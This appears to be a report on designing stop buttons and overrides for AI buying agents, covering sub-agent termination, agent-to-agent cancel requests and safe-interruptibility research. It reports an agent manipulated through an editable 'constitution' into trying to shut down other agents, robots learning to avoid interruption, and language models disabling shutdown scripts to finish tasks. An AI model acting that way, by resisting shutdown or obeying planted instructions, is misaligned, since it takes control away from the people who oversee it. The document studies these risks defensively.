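A pause is usually the best first step, because the manager may be wrong. The owner who took Flux offline over a false alarm would have lost less by pausing it. But a pause does not extend the other side's deadlines, so if the supplier's offer expires at 5 p.m., the manager has to decide by then. The manager also has to be careful when replacing a decision the agent has already acted on. The quantity has to be changed in the stored limits and the payment mandate as well as in the agent's instructions.

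### An override step by step

At 2 p.m. on 12 February, the buying agent has an unanswered offer of $140 a chair with the supplier. It has also asked the scheduling agent to look for a delivery slot, and the scheduling agent has started a background job that checks the lift calendar every hour. The manager decides to cancel the order. In a well-designed system, the override would go like this:

1. The manager presses a stop button on the order's page in the office's own software.
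2. The software checks that the manager's account has permission to stop this order.
3. It marks the order number as stopped. From then on, the orchestrator delivers no agent's message and runs no tool call for that order.
4. It blocks the payment mandate and withdraws the agents' access to the lift calendar.
5. It ends the running agents, their sub-agents and the hourly background job.
6. It sets aside any message that arrives from the supplier so that a person can read it.
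7. It sends the supplier a prepared notice withdrawing the $140 offer.
8. It shows the manager what has stopped, what has not, and which commitments remain.

The order of the steps matters because ending every process can take time or fail, but after step 3 an agent that is still running cannot use the orchestrator to contact the supplier. Step 4 covers routes that bypass the orchestrator. Without step 4, the mandate would remain valid until 20 February.

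#### Who may stop it

Early versions of OpenClaw checked what a stop message said but not who sent it. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) records that unauthorised senders could use the stop phrases to disrupt other people's sessions. OpenClaw fixed this in March 2026 by checking the sender. If the office's system had the same fault, a rival buyer could halt the negotiation on the last day the chairs were available.

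The check should use a signed-in account, since a display name is easy to copy. It should be quick, because a manager who has to find a password while an agent is placing orders may be too late. One compromise is to let any employee pause an order for 30 minutes but let only the manager or a deputy cancel it. A mistaken pause would do limited harm. If the software allowed each person only one pause, nobody could block an order by pausing it repeatedly.

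Agents should be able to request a pause but not to shut one another down. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" in a document he could edit. He later added a "security test day" to the document, and Ash followed its instructions and tried to shut down other agents.

#### Reaching every sub-agent

An agent that delegates work can leave many sub-agents running. By default, an OpenClaw agent may have five active sub-agents, and nesting can go five levels deep. One request could in theory have 3,905 descendants (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125).

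OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains how far different events reach down this tree:

| What happens to the parent agent | What happens to its sub-agents |
|---|---|
| the user sends `/stop` in its chat | they stop, and the software clears the parent's queue |
| a program aborts the whole session | they stop, but the queue survives unless the program asks to clear it |
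| a program aborts the chat without naming a particular run | they continue |
| the parent finishes or runs out of time | they continue |

The case in the last row makes the time limits that developers rely on less effective. For example, a 15-minute limit on the buying agent would not stop a sub-agent that it had started in minute 14.

Even `/stop` does not end commands that an agent deliberately started in the background, so the endless scripts that Ash once launched might have survived it. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' tests also had a periodic check-in, every 30 minutes by default, and could schedule jobs for set times. A stop that ended only the current run would leave the check-in and scheduled jobs in place, and the agent could be active again half an hour later. The office's software should therefore keep a list of every process, schedule and sub-agent that belongs to an order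 number.

Switching off the computer may not stop the work permanently. In the current version of OpenClaw, unfinished sub-agents can resume after a restart, even after an abrupt shutdown, if the software can confirm that the original user's permissions still apply. Sub-agents that a user explicitly stopped do not resume. Somebody who ended the program as Yue did would have to check for resumed work after restarting it.

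OpenClaw reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete stop as an error. This is a good model for step 8, because a manager who sees "stopped" will probably stop watching the exchange.

#### Messages and offers in transit

When a person stops an exchange, some messages will still be waiting in a queue. If the supplier's "$145 and we deliver on the 26th" arrived at 1:59 p.m. and the buying agent has not processed it, the software might restart the agent to answer it. OpenClaw (2026) dealt with this by recording a cutoff when `/stop` arrives and skipping older queued messages. The office should keep the skipped messages, because one may be an acceptance.

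What the manager has to do next depends on how far each offer had got:

| State at 2 p.m. | What the stop leaves behind | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| the buying agent has written "we accept", but the orchestrator has not sent it | nothing | delete the message |
| the office's $140 offer has reached the supplier | an offer the supplier may still accept | withdraw it |
| the supplier's $145 offer has reached the office | no commitment by the office | decline it or let it expire |
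| both sides have agreed on 40 chairs | an order that may bind the office | ask the supplier to reduce it to 25 |
| the scheduling agent has booked the lift | a booking nobody may need | cancel it if no delivery is coming |

Stopping the software cannot undo an agreement, so the fourth case depends on the supplier's goodwill and the law. The other cases are quick to settle if the office's records show which messages it sent out and when.

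### What a cancel request obliges the other side to do

The office can end its own agents' work, but it can only ask the supplier to end work on the supplier's side. In A2A, the standard that connects agents from different firms, the office sends a cancel request for a particular task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the supplier's server to check that the office has the right to cancel the task. The server then tries to cancel it and returns the task's updated state. The specification doesn't guarantee success, because the task may already have ended or reached a stage at which the server doesn't support cancelling.

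| What the office does | How the supplier's server responds |
|---|---|
| cancels a task that is under way | tries to cancel it and returns its current state |
| cancels a task that has already ended | returns an error |
| sends the same cancel request twice | treats the two like one, or reports that it can no longer find the task |
| sends a new message to a cancelled task | refuses it |

The definition of the cancel request does not require an agent to undo completed steps. If the supplier's agent has already reserved a lorry, the task can end as "cancelled" with the lorry still booked. The supplier's agent may also have passed part of the work to a courier's agent. The office has no direct connection to the courier's agent, so it depends on the supplier to forward the request.

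The office also needs the task's number, which the request must include. Ghumare points out that an ordinary A2A call returns only when the task has ended or needs input, so the number may arrive too late. The office can avoid this by asking for an immediate reply when it starts the task, or by using a streaming connection, which delivers the task's details first. Otherwise, it can ask the server for a list of its tasks and look for the one still running. If the supplier's agent answers with plain messages and never creates a task, there is nothing to cancel, and the office just stops writing.

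Products differ in how much information the cancelling side receives. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its A2A cancel command, tells clients to expect no more updates on the task if the agent supports cancelling. The cancel request must be empty, although the general A2A specification has a field for a reason. The defence company Anduril requires more of agents on its own platform, which does not use A2A for cancelling. Under Anduril's *Cancel task*, an agent that has received a task decides whether it can still be cancelled, then must either mark the task as ended or reject the request with an explanation.

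Anduril's rule would suit a purchase well. A manager who reads "Rejected: the lorry left at 1:40 p.m." knows to ring the driver, while one who sees only an unchanged task state knows just that something went wrong. The office and the supplier could agree to exchange such reasons, which A2A leaves optional.

### Two principals, two stop buttons

The office and the supplier can each stop their own agent at any time, but neither can control the other's. This is sensible, since a buyer who could halt the seller's agent could also stop it from selling to somebody else. However, each side sometimes sees the other go quiet without knowing why. The office's agent may have crashed, a manager may have paused it, or it may be waiting to see whether the supplier will lower its price.

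A cancelled task doesn't settle what happened to the offers made in it. The two firms should therefore agree before the talks what each signal means:

| What the supplier receives | What the two firms could agree it means |
|---|---|
| no reply by the stated time | the latest offer lapses, and silence never counts as acceptance |
| "paused until 3 p.m." | existing offers keep their original expiry times, and neither agent sends new ones |
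| "offer 7 withdrawn" | the supplier can no longer accept offer 7 |
| "talks ended" | all open offers lapse, but completed orders stand |

The third signal can cross with an acceptance. Suppose the office sends its withdrawal at 2:00:01, the supplier's agent accepts the offer at 2:00:02, and the withdrawal arrives at 2:00:03. The office's log shows the withdrawal first, and the supplier's shows the acceptance first. Both logs are accurate, and resolving the dispute could cost more than the chairs.

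The rule that an order binds the office only if it comes with a signed mandate would also avoid this dispute. The office would not send a mandate after a withdrawal, so an acceptance that crossed with the withdrawal would not create a binding order. The supplier would have to wait for the mandate, but a short deadline would limit the delay.

The office also needs a rule for when the supplier's agent stops replying. If the supplier's manager shuts down that agent after the sale but before delivery, the scheduling agent should not wait indefinitely with the lift reserved. It could wait until a fixed time and then refer the matter to the purchasing manager, who can telephone the supplier.

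A withdrawal should have the same effect whether a person or an agent caused it. The supplier cannot check whether a manager intervened, so an exception for human overrides would let either agent escape a bad deal by falsely claiming an override. Keeping the reason for a withdrawal private also helps the office hide its price limit.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

Before language models became common, researchers worried about a different effect of stopping an agent. An agent that learns from rewards might learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, staff have to switch the robot off and bring it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its owners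 still want the boxes from outside.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Suppose carrying in a box earns 10 points, sorting one earns 6, and staff interrupt half the trips outside, which then earn nothing. *Sarsa*, a common learning method, values a situation by the actions that actually follow. It puts the value of going outside at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

which is less than 6, so the robot stays indoors. *Q-learning*, another common method, values a situation by the best action available there:

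max(10, 0) = 10.

The robot then keeps going outside, because the interruptions do not change its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong called an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not change the behaviour it eventually learns. They proved that Q-learning has this property, provided the agent can still explore enough, and that Sarsa lacks it. They repaired Sarsa by having it learn from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

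Interrupting one agent can also change what the others learn. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the office's manager stops the buying agent whenever the price passes $145. Even if the buying agent learns nothing from this, the supplier's agent may learn that talks with this office end above $145.

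They found conditions that prevent such effects when every agent can observe the others' actions. Those conditions are not enough when each agent observes only its own actions and treats the others as part of its surroundings, but the agents can then detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their learning. This works inside one company, but the supplier has no reason to discard useful information about a customer. The supplier would also need a signal that marks each interruption, which the office may want to keep private.

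These results apply only partly to language models. A model is not normally trained while it negotiates, so stopping the buying agent does not change the model. The agent's stored notes may still record the interruption, however, and a developer who later trains a model on past negotiations could bring back the original problem. If that training rewards completed purchases, every purchase that a manager stopped counts as a failure.

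A language model can also resist being stopped even if it has never been stopped before. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the series ended. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown script to finish the problems, even when told not to interfere with it. In some conditions, a model did this in up to 97% of runs. All the models tested are well behind current ones, and the rates varied a great deal with the wording of the instructions. The models could interfere only because they had access to the script, so the office should run its stop button on a system that its agents cannot access.

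### Legal duties and company rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

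An agent that buys chairs would probably not count as high-risk, while one that screens job applicants would. The "safe state" is a useful standard for both. If the software halts the buying agent after it has paid but before it has passed on the delivery details, 40 boxes may still arrive with nobody to receive them. A safe state for the chair order would include a person who knows about the delivery.

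Microsoft wants to build models that accept being stopped. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

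A model trained this way might have obeyed Yue's second message. It would still need to tell the real Chris from the impostor, because a model that readily accepts shutdown may accept it from the wrong person. The code covers only Microsoft's models, so the office could not assume that a supplier's agent built on another company's model would follow it.
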